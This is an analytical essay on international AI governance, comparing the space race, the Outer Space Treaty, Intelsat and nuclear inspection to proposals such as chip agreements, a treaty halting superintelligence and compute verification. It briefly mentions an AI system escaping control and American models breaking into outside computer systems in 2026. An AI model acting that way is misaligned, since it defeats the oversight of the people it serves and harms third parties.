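The race to the Moon had an end that everyone could recognise. Once the United States had won, it could stop, and NASA stated in its budget proposal in 1973 that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no more money. AI has no such finishing line, because a rival could always overtake the leader with its next model. A government that waited to cooperate until it had won might therefore wait indefinitely.

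Another reason Kennedy could offer a share of Apollo was that the American state owned it. Private contractors built most of the hardware, but NASA was the customer. When Kennedy wanted no public dissent, NASA's administrator, James Webb, telephoned the agency's centres and told them to say nothing. A president would find it harder to offer China a share of AI models that belong to private companies.

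The Moon race differs most from an AI race in what the winner gains. Landing on the Moon brought prestige and demonstrated powerful rockets, but it gave the United States no new means of coercing anyone. The Soviet Union was as secure after losing as before, so enmity, in the sense used in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, was low. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm it could not accept defeat so calmly and would have more reason to take risks. But AI also gives rivals a motive to cooperate that was missing in 1963. A failed Moon landing would have killed a few astronauts, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm both countries, whichever had built it.

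## The Outer Space Treaty, agreed before anyone reached the Moon

When Apollo 11's astronauts planted an American flag on the Moon in July 1969, NASA announced that this was not a claim to territory (Buono, 2025, *The Province of All Mankind*). Any such claim would have broken the Outer Space Treaty, which had taken effect 21 months earlier, so governments had settled the basic rules before anyone won the race.

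### From resolutions to a treaty

Lawyers had argued about when to write space law since before the first satellite. Early in 1957, the US Navy's Chester Ward compared writing it to drafting a highway code without knowing what cars could do. Others pointed to the failure to control the atomic bomb and concluded that rules had to come before the technology made rivalry hard to reverse.

For years the Soviet Union refused to discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad. According to the State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union dropped this condition after the test ban treaty of August 1963. On 19 September, the day before Kennedy proposed a joint flight to the Moon, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the UN that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. On 17 October, the General Assembly unanimously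 called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. On 13 December, it declared that everyone was free to explore space and celestial bodies and that no state could claim them.

These resolutions were not binding, and the Moon was coming within reach. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing there in February 1966, and an American one followed four months later. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and the American and Soviet governments both submitted drafts on 16 June. Goldberg (1966), the American ambassador to the UN, wrote in *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* that the speed of progress in space "requires that we allow no delay".

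The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space, and the United States soon accepted the broader scope. Two NASA lawyers, Dembling and Arons, found in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967) that the first three articles came almost entirely from the Soviet draft. The Soviet Union, which later lost the race to the Moon, supplied much of the treaty's wording, though its draft borrowed heavily from the 1963 declaration that both countries had supported.

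The hardest disputes were about access. The United States wanted a right to enter Moon bases at any time, while the Soviet Union would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviets also wanted any country that hosted one power's satellite-tracking station to offer the same facilities to the others. Washington replied that it could not commit other countries. In the end, the Soviet Union gave up its demand on tracking stations and the United States accepted reciprocal visits.

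Poorer countries wanted a share of the benefits. Brazil persuaded negotiators to move a clause about benefiting all countries from the preamble to Article I, where it would be binding. But the US Senate's foreign relations committee recorded its understanding that the United States could still decide how to share the results of its own space activities. Liberia's president, William Tubman, called unsuccessfully for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration.

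Governments began signing the treaty on 27 January 1967, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to none.

### What the treaty permits and forbids

The table summarises the four most important articles for a race, from the United Nations text.

| Article | Main rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | All states may explore and use space, for the benefit of all countries | How to share the benefits |
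| II | No state may claim any part of space, including by using or occupying it | Whether anyone may own material dug out of the Moon |
| IV | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, and no military bases or weapons tests on celestial bodies | Conventional weapons in orbit, military satellites, and missiles that only pass through space |
| XII | States may visit each other's installations on the Moon, reciprocally and with reasonable notice | Inspection of satellites |

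Some American critics feared that the Soviet Union could keep inspectors out of its Moon bases by choosing not to visit anyone else's. No country has built a base there, so nobody knows how well Article XII would work. A state may leave the treaty on one year's notice.

### Why the rivals agreed

Neither government could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each had a reason to limit what the winner could take. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence analysts doubted that the Soviet Union was trying to match Apollo's schedule, but they could not rule it out. They thought a Soviet landing was possible from about mid-1969 (quoted in The Space Review).

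The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* argues that this was Johnson's motive. It says Johnson wanted to cut space spending to pay for the Vietnam War, and needed to ensure that a Soviet victory in the space race would not give Moscow control of the Moon. The essay's main evidence is a State Department paper (1966) that recommended "de-fusing" the space race. But that paper dates from October, five months after Johnson proposed the treaty. The essay also describes Khrushchev weighing the death of the rocket designer Korolev in January 1966, although Khrushchev had lost power in 1964. The essay shows that some officials thought rules could help slow the race, but not that this was why Johnson proposed them.

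By around 1967, American analysts had decided that the Soviet programme could not compete with Apollo, according to The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain*. The Senate still approved the treaty that year, so uncertainty about who would win cannot fully explain why the United States accepted it.

Each side also had reason to fear the other's claims. Buono quotes a State Department paper warning that territorial claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth". A Soviet probe had carried emblems to the Moon in 1959. Moscow claimed no territory, but lawyers had discussed whether it could.

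The superpowers probably accepted the treaty's limits mainly because they gave up little by doing so. A bomb in orbit would have been less accurate than a missile launched from the ground or a submarine, and neither country had much use for a military base on the Moon. The negotiators left out bans that might have been harder to accept. Both superpowers already had military satellites and kept them. India wanted to ban conventional weapons in space too, but an American policy paper published by the State Department favoured keeping the option of non-nuclear weapons against missiles and satellites. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. Buono thinks this goes too far, because the treaty became the basis for four later agreements and gave opponents of space weapons a standard to appeal to.

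Finally, each side could see much of what the other was doing. The United States had supported the 1963 ban without inspections because it expected its tracking systems to detect launches and objects in orbit. These systems could not reveal what was inside a satellite, but verification only had to catch violations large enough to matter. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union could hide a few nuclear weapons in orbit, but said that so few would not be a significant threat.

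Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead partway around the Earth and then drop it from orbit. The test rockets carried no nuclear warheads, but some American officials considered this a violation. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said it was not, because the weapon did not complete an orbit, and the White House chose not to press the matter. Washington could tolerate an ambiguous breach because it considered the weapon inferior to ordinary missiles.

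### How the odds change a bargain

Negotiating before anyone has a clear lead can help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the prize for winning a race is worth 100 and each side loses 20 by racing. At even odds, each expects 30 from racing (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with a 50–50 split. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 70 from racing. It would refuse 50 but accept 75, and its rival would prefer the remaining 25 to an expected loss of 10.

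| Leader's chance of winning | Leader expects from racing | Rival expects from racing | Leader's share in a deal that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 70% | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| 90% | 70 | −10 | 70 to 100 |

Some deal is possible in every row, because calling off the race saves 40 in total. But if one side pulls ahead during the talks, the terms shift in its favour, so a government that expects its lead to grow has a reason to delay. The example also assumes that the weaker side would otherwise keep racing. If it would drop out when its chances became poor, the leader might offer nothing.

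The harder obstacle is trusting the leader to share after winning. Suppose two sides with even odds of winning agree that only one will build the technology and will then give the other half its value. The side that waits gives up an expected 30 for a promised 50, so it should agree only if it thinks the promise is at least 60% likely to be kept. Once the builder has the technology, however, keeping the promise means giving up 50. If the technology also gives it power over its rival, perhaps nobody could force it to share.

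The Outer Space Treaty largely avoided this problem because the winner only had to refrain from claiming the Moon, not hand anything over. The United States kept that promise before a television audience of more than 600 million, but would have gained little by breaking it. Even symbolic sharing was contentious. NASA had discussed planting the UN flag alongside the American one, and members of Congress threatened the agency's funding if it did.

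### The agreement that asked states to share

In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed another treaty, for the Moon alone. Developing countries wanted it to settle who would benefit from mining. The General Assembly adopted the resulting Moon Agreement in 1979. It declares the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", and says that nobody may own the surface, what lies beneath it or "natural resources in place". It also calls for states to share the benefits of those resources fairly under an international system, which Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported was still undefined.

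American diplomats had helped draft the agreement, but it met fierce opposition at home. The L-5 Society, a group that wanted people to settle in space, argued that no company would invest in mining equipment if it had to share the profits with countries that had paid nothing. Alexander Haig, then president of the aerospace company United Technologies, wrote that developing countries intended to gain control of critical raw materials and access to the technology. The Reagan administration rejected the agreement, and no president has sent it to the Senate. The Soviet Union and China did not join either.

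In 1967 the United States gave up territorial claims it did not want to make, whereas the Moon Agreement would have limited profits its companies hoped to earn. By the time of that agreement, it was also the only country to have landed people on the Moon, so its refusal fits the worry that winners will not share. But the Soviet Union also stayed out, even though it had lost the race and proposed the first major draft. Winning was therefore not the only reason to refuse, since any state that expected to mine the Moon one day had something to lose under the agreement.

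### The new contest at the lunar south pole

The question Article II left open now matters in practice because the United States and China both plan to land people near the Moon's south pole, where ice could provide drinking water and rocket fuel. China aims to land there by 2030. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, named after NASA's new Moon programme. The Accords state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory, and provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations to prevent interference.

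O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, objects that keeping others out of any area, even for safety, violates Article II. But the treaty also requires states to consult one another before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, so some distance between operations seems consistent with it. Still, a safety zone that covered the only good ice deposit for miles around would be hard to distinguish from a territorial claim.

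Countries are forming two groups around different projects. In autumn 2024, 44 countries had signed the Artemis Accords and 13 were taking part in the lunar research station that China is planning with Russia, according to The Space Review's *Space isn't all about the "race"*. No country belonged to both, and neither arrangement is legally binding.

The belief that whoever arrives first will set the rules has also returned. FDD's *Fly Me to the Moon* (2026), from a Washington think tank, predicts that the country that establishes a lasting presence on the Moon will probably gain influence over the rules there. It also says that beating the Soviets gave Washington a central role in shaping the norms that followed Apollo. The dates do not support that reading very well, since the basic rules were agreed before the landing and neither superpower accepted the most ambitious later attempt to add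 to them.

The prediction about the new contest is more plausible. States still disagree about mining, and the first to arrive can choose the best site and start a practice that others find hard to reverse. Something similar happened in 1957, when no government objected to the Soviet satellite Sputnik passing over its territory, and flying over other countries in orbit soon became accepted practice. This made it easier for the United States to defend its spy satellites against Soviet objections, so the Soviet Union could not keep its rival from benefiting from a rule it had helped create.

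### How well the treaty fits AI

Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, sees the treaty as encouraging for people trying to govern AI. She argues that rivals were able to agree on an uncertain new technology during the Cold War partly because they did not try to settle everything. She also lists weaknesses, including that the treaty's drafters did not anticipate private companies such as SpaceX.

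That criticism is only partly fair. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private organisations do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Dembling and Arons thought this would require at least licensing and enforced rules. Article VI may be the most useful part of the treaty to copy for AI, since companies build the leading models. A similar clause would have made the US government answerable to other governments when American models broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

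The treaty's central bargain is harder to copy. In 1967 the superpowers gave up weapons that were worse than the ones they already had. Limits on frontier AI would restrict something that governments and companies want now and already use, so they are more like the mining rules of 1979 than the ban on bombs in orbit. Breaches would also be harder to detect. A rocket launch is visible from far away, but a forbidden training run could look from outside like permitted work in the same data centre. A small breach could also matter more. Vance could dismiss a few hidden bombs because they would not have changed the balance of power, but a single hidden AI project might change it if AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage.

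The treaty also did not stop the race to the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building their rockets after signing it, and it only reduced what the winner could claim. Governments might similarly promise not to use a lead in AI to disable another state's nuclear forces, but the losers would have to trust the winner to keep its word. It would be easier to ban uses that no major power wants yet, such as letting an AI system decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons. Such a ban is worth agreeing on early, before anyone depends on what it forbids, though it would leave most of the reasons to race.

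## Proposed international bodies for AI: an inspectorate or a shared project

Sam Altman mentioned the IAEA to the US Senate in May 2023. That month, he and two other leaders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a similar body for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect the systems of any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and limit deployment. Individual countries would still decide other matters, such as what an AI may say.

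The same year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, divided the work among four possible bodies.

| Body | Job | Models for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
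| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency | Persuading states to join and keeping standards up to date |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi and the IAEA's fuel bank | Useful systems can also do harm |
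| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers compute and models | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to companies' models |

The researchers also judged which tasks would help manage rivalry between states. They answered "yes" for only two, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They answered "maybe" for developing frontier AI jointly and for sharing access to it, and "no" for safety research, building consensus and setting standards. Most proposals to prevent a race centre on the "yes" or "maybe" tasks. Some would create an inspectorate with power over chips, and others would have states build the technology together.

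### An inspectorate backed by the supply of chips

The UN secretary-general and the Pope also called for an IAEA for AI in 2023. Critics attacked the idea, and its supporters had no substantive plan to defend, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield's own plan starts with national rules. A company that wanted to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) would have to notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and check these national systems, in five stages:

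1. National AI safety institutes test the same generation of frontier models and share the results.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to exchange data and divide research between them.
3. Governments turn the institutes' methods into common standards at international summits.
4. The agency checks compliance, at first by comparing companies' published policies with their promises and later by monitoring chips remotely.
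5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps checking randomly chosen racks for tampering.

Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology by helping members with skills and compute. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA didn't agree its standard inspection arrangements until more than a decade after its founding. AI may develop too quickly to give governments that long. The starting point has also weakened, since in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American order that used the 10²⁶ threshold.

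To give states a reason to join, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement could sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. They would begin with a register of chips, which could rely on reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Next they would record who was responsible for each chip and audit the records at random, then require security features in the chips themselves. They would not withhold chips from states outside the agency until the fourth stage.

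This could be a powerful incentive because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile would not last a state long. The supply is also unusually concentrated. Many steps in chipmaking depend on between one and three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would not affect most of the electronics industry, since only about one chip in 400,000 is of the relevant kind.

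Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries, but notes that American export controls already do so. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to satisfy an agency before buying chips.

The larger problem is that, in Belfield's view, American allies would probably set up the agency without China because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fear of spying. Both superpowers belonged to the IAEA from the start. An AI agency without China might harmonise rules among countries that are not racing each other, but do little about the contest between the United States and China. Belfield replies that the chip agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to the best chips. But China would have to admit inspectors from a body run by America's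 allies, and the offer would become less attractive as Chinese chips improved.

### A treaty to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would include China from the beginning. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

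The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could withdraw older models whose weights were already public, so the draft would restrict further training of them.

A cap on unmonitored chips supports these limits. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster would therefore be a poor way to carry out a banned run.

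This protection would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations would reach the level that now takes 10²⁴, and the same 16 chips could finish it in nine days. The draft therefore restricts research that would make frontier training more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This would be much harder than counting chips, since people may not need a large laboratory to develop a useful idea.

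The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council and would pay for the organisation. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states might join the council later or take part in some discussions, but ordinary members would have no vote.

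If a Brazilian company wanted to train a model in the middle range, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission, under rules Brazil had not voted on. The draft is still more equal than the NPT in one way, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits as everyone else, but this also gives them more to lose by signing.

The council would have to approve "challenge inspections", visits to sites where a state suspects cheating. Because it decides by consensus, either power could apparently veto a visit to its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by protecting each side's right to gather its own intelligence. Against other states, members could use export bans and sanctions, then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. If one of the two leading powers cheated, the main penalty would probably be that the other resumed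 development.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead, useful AI systems that would never be built, and the exposure of some secrets to inspectors. As a first step, they suggest measures to build confidence and make AI work more transparent.

### A slower race in the open

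AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a third design, called Plan A, as a story. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the other's compute if the arrangement broke down. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

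Publishing all research would remove much of the reason to race, because no company or state could expect to keep a discovery to itself. It would also require the United States to give up the lead that its government says it wants. A secret project could still use everybody else's published work, so the plan depends heavily on finding hidden compute.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a complete agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no decision procedures. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan assumes Washington can suddenly command industry as Beijing does, while Beijing becomes as open to auditors as Washington. Outside experts could help a government interpret what it saw, but could not give it the legal power to act.

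The three designs differ most over China and over who would make decisions.

| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Probably American allies, without China | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, with companies in many countries |
| Aim | Safer development | A halt, possibly for decades | Delay until 2040 |
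| Decisions | Governments agree standards at summits | The United States and China, each with a veto | No clear procedure, according to critics |
| Benefits | Advanced chips, skills and compute | Use of existing AI and supervised chips | Access to frontier research |
| Penalties | Loss of advanced chips | Export bans, sanctions and disruption of projects | Threat to destroy compute |

Other proposals from 2026 would require less of governments. On 2 July, Altman called for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, see some value in his proposal but want an international agency, because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. A US-led forum would probably be quicker to set up, but China would have little reason to follow its rules.

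Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, welcomed a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Greminger (2026) describes an approach in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. He argues that even strategic rivals can cooperate if they see the same threat. Seeing the same threat might be a good start if the race is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state that shared the fear would still gain by racing.

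Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, also appeal to earlier successes in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Infectious disease is a mixed precedent, though, because the international rules in force when SARS appeared did not require China to report it.

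### Where the nuclear model fits badly

Hatz reviews research on the nuclear analogy and finds that scholars borrow the IAEA's inspections, the control of scarce materials and the logic of deterrence. They also use nuclear history to explain what would not work for AI and to make ambitious proposals seem less strange. Hatz argues that these uses do not require the two technologies to be very similar. That is true of a warning, but a proposal to copy an institution depends on AI sharing the features of nuclear technology that made the institution work.

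Nuclear inspection relies on a boundary between permitted and forbidden use. The IAEA can check whether uranium has gone missing from a power programme. An inspector who found an AI model would learn little about its purpose, because the same model can do civilian and military work. Belfield avoids this problem by asking whether development is safe, and Scher and colleagues avoid it by setting numerical limits. Under their draft, any unauthorised work that breaches the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule is much easier to apply than a test of intentions, but the number of computing operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Rivals could also keep competing over military uses of permitted models.

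Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than critics sometimes suggest. The IAEA inspects privately owned power stations because the state has accepted obligations on the owners' behalf. But companies can still prevent a government from accepting such obligations. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears, especially if some inspectors came from China.

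Two classes of membership are harder to avoid. In a chip agreement, the countries that make chips would matter most, and the rest would be customers. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. An agency that restricted smaller states first would therefore resemble the later stages of nuclear governance, but without the mutual restraint that supported them.

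Hatz notes that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk, whereas the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on product safety law and ideas about responsible innovation. Scholars who start from weapons can easily miss how states have shared commercial technology. Hatz searched only for works in English, so the review is a poor guide to how Chinese scholars read the same history.

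### Intelsat, the shared satellite system

One such case began in May 1961, when Kennedy announced plans for a global system of communications satellites in the same speech that launched Apollo. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces how that system became an international organisation under American control.

The United States had launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and was well ahead of other countries. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and hoped satellite links would win friends in developing countries. It also wanted to keep AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, from building its own system. AT&T, whose best customers were in the United States and Europe, favoured medium-altitude satellites, which moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. Officials preferred satellites that stay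 above the same point on Earth, because they worked with simpler ground stations and suited poorer countries better.

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a satellite communications system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares, and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

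The United States kept the negotiations away from the UN, where it feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country. It dealt mainly with the western Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. In August 1964, two years after Congress acted, the parties signed interim agreements founding the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat).

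Members invested in the system and received votes according to how much they expected to use it, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States a majority. Forethought puts the US share at 60.1% initially, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, which would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%. The initial share was probably 61%, which would have fallen to 50.6%.

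The United States could block any decision, but for 14 kinds of important decision it needed the support of partners holding another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions, including budgets and launches, dropped to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not prevent them if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

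The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Until 1979 they had no rocket of their own that could carry communications satellites to the high orbits Intelsat used, and from 1965 the US government barred the launch of competing communications satellites from the United States. Joining Intelsat also gave members satellite service, a return on their investment, the right to own ground stations, and free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts if their price and quality were competitive.

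The Europeans also obtained a promise of new negotiations. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe accepted poor terms for a few years in the hope of better ones later. The Americans knew they had to agree to new negotiations to get early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Talks on the permanent agreements began in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. The terms capped the American vote at 40%, created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised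 it in 2001.

Intelsat provides better evidence that a leading state can set the rules than the atomic monopoly does. The United States wrote much of the 1964 agreement while nobody else could build the system, and other countries accepted it because they had no good alternative. But American control lasted only about eight and a half years, and it applied to allies. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States had created Intelsat partly to win its race with the Soviet Union, and Intelsat did not end that race.

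### Whether allies could build AI on the same terms

Forethought suggests that the United States and some close allies could model a joint AGI project on Intelsat. A few founding members would have full access to the technology. Votes would be weighted in America's favour, and major decisions would require extra support. The founders would start with an interim agreement and could later admit other countries with more limited access. Forethought does not take a position on whether a joint project is desirable.

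The allies would have more to bargain with than in 1964, when the United States needed little from them except radio frequencies and ground stations. It now depends on chips from TSMC and machines from ASML. The size of the possible gains might also help, since even a small share of an enormous economic boom could be worth more than a country could earn alone.

The interim agreement is the hardest part to copy. Europe could safely wait for better terms because a few years of control over satellites did not give Washington the power to cancel the renegotiation. If AGI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage during the interim period, nobody could make it give up control afterwards. Forethought lists how to enforce the agreement in that situation as an unsolved question, and adds that Washington might be less willing to accept dilution of its control if its lead were growing.

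The allies' leverage would also fade once the United States had enough chips, so they would need protection from the start. For example, they could keep some of the project's data centres on their own soil, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread out nuclear plants. But spreading out the data centres would make theft easier and training less efficient.

Military use is another difficulty. Armed forces ran separate satellite systems for classified messages, yet American arms-export rules still kept some technical information from Intelsat. AGI would have so many military uses that separating them from civilian ones would be much harder. Forethought thinks a project might be feasible if it admitted only the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). But this would do little to reassure China. Forethought recognises that including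 China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but also slow negotiations and make decisions harder.

### CERN, the F-35 and a project without the United States

People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI". European countries pooled their money in CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Belfield sees the same cost pressure in AI but thinks the comparison fails on who could join. CERN and the International Space Station can include rivals because they mainly do science with little military value. He considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable.

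Belfield instead compares his preferred project to the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with a group of allies. Each ally's contribution affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and when it got its aircraft. In the AI version, Washington would make the final decisions, but it would consult allies and companies, and they could leave. The project would train models at heavily guarded sites in the United States, then send copies to licensed organisations in member countries. Belfield likens this to an enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel under IAEA supervision.

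He uses his own judgement to rank the allied project against private companies and a purely American effort on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. One argument for peacefulness is that an American president could not easily persuade several governments and companies to take part in a secret surprise attack. That seems right, but Beijing might pay more attention to its rivals having combined nearly all the world's leading chip suppliers and AI companies. Agreements with adversaries are also the fifth and last phase of the plan, and by then China would have had years to respond with a project of its own.

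The financial argument has weakened for the United States, which may want its allies' chips and talent but has less need of their money. Belfield expected a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies. Five American companies now plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 alone, some of it outside AI.

By contrast, no mid-sized economy could easily afford to compete alone. Belfield suggests that if Washington excluded these countries, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. That would be at most €20 billion a year, or about 3% of what the five American companies plan to spend.

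Their control of supplies matters more than their money. By keeping chips and machines for themselves, these countries could slow an American project as well as help their own. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for protection against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. The threat of a separate project may therefore be more useful than the project itself. It could win the allies better terms in an American-led project, which Europe's empty threat could not do in 1964. Carrying out the threat would add another competitor to the race.

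Any single project would also concentrate power. With fewer rivals close behind, its managers would have more time for testing, but whoever controlled those managers would control the most capable AI in the world. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Having several governments watch each other would offer some protection, but not much if one of them had the final say. AI Futures Project would instead let dozens of companies reach the frontier, so that none has a commanding lead. Governments would then have to monitor all of them, and a serious failure at any one could still harm everyone.

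## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so the IAEA's inspectors have something to measure. An agency for AI would need a substitute, and in most proposals it is the chips that supply compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives two of the main reasons for choosing chips. Frontier training needs a huge amount of compute, which has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and the equipment takes up enough space for others to notice it. Electricity and algorithms are less suitable because, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up hardly any space.

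The production of frontier AI chips depends on a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, only TSMC can package frontier chips with their memory on a large scale, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. So few plants are involved that governments could, as a last resort, stop all production of new AI chips.

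### The arithmetic of a training run

Developers measure a training run by the number of calculations it takes:

**Training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training**

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. The chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of their top speed, a share known as utilisation. The run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds). A hidden site with 10,000 of the same chips would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to do the same work.

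Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four limit the number of operations in a training run, with limits from 10²⁴, in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷. The formula gives the time a hidden site would need to reach each limit.

| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days |
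| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years |

A low ceiling rules out more of the dangerous models, but inspectors then have to find much smaller sites.

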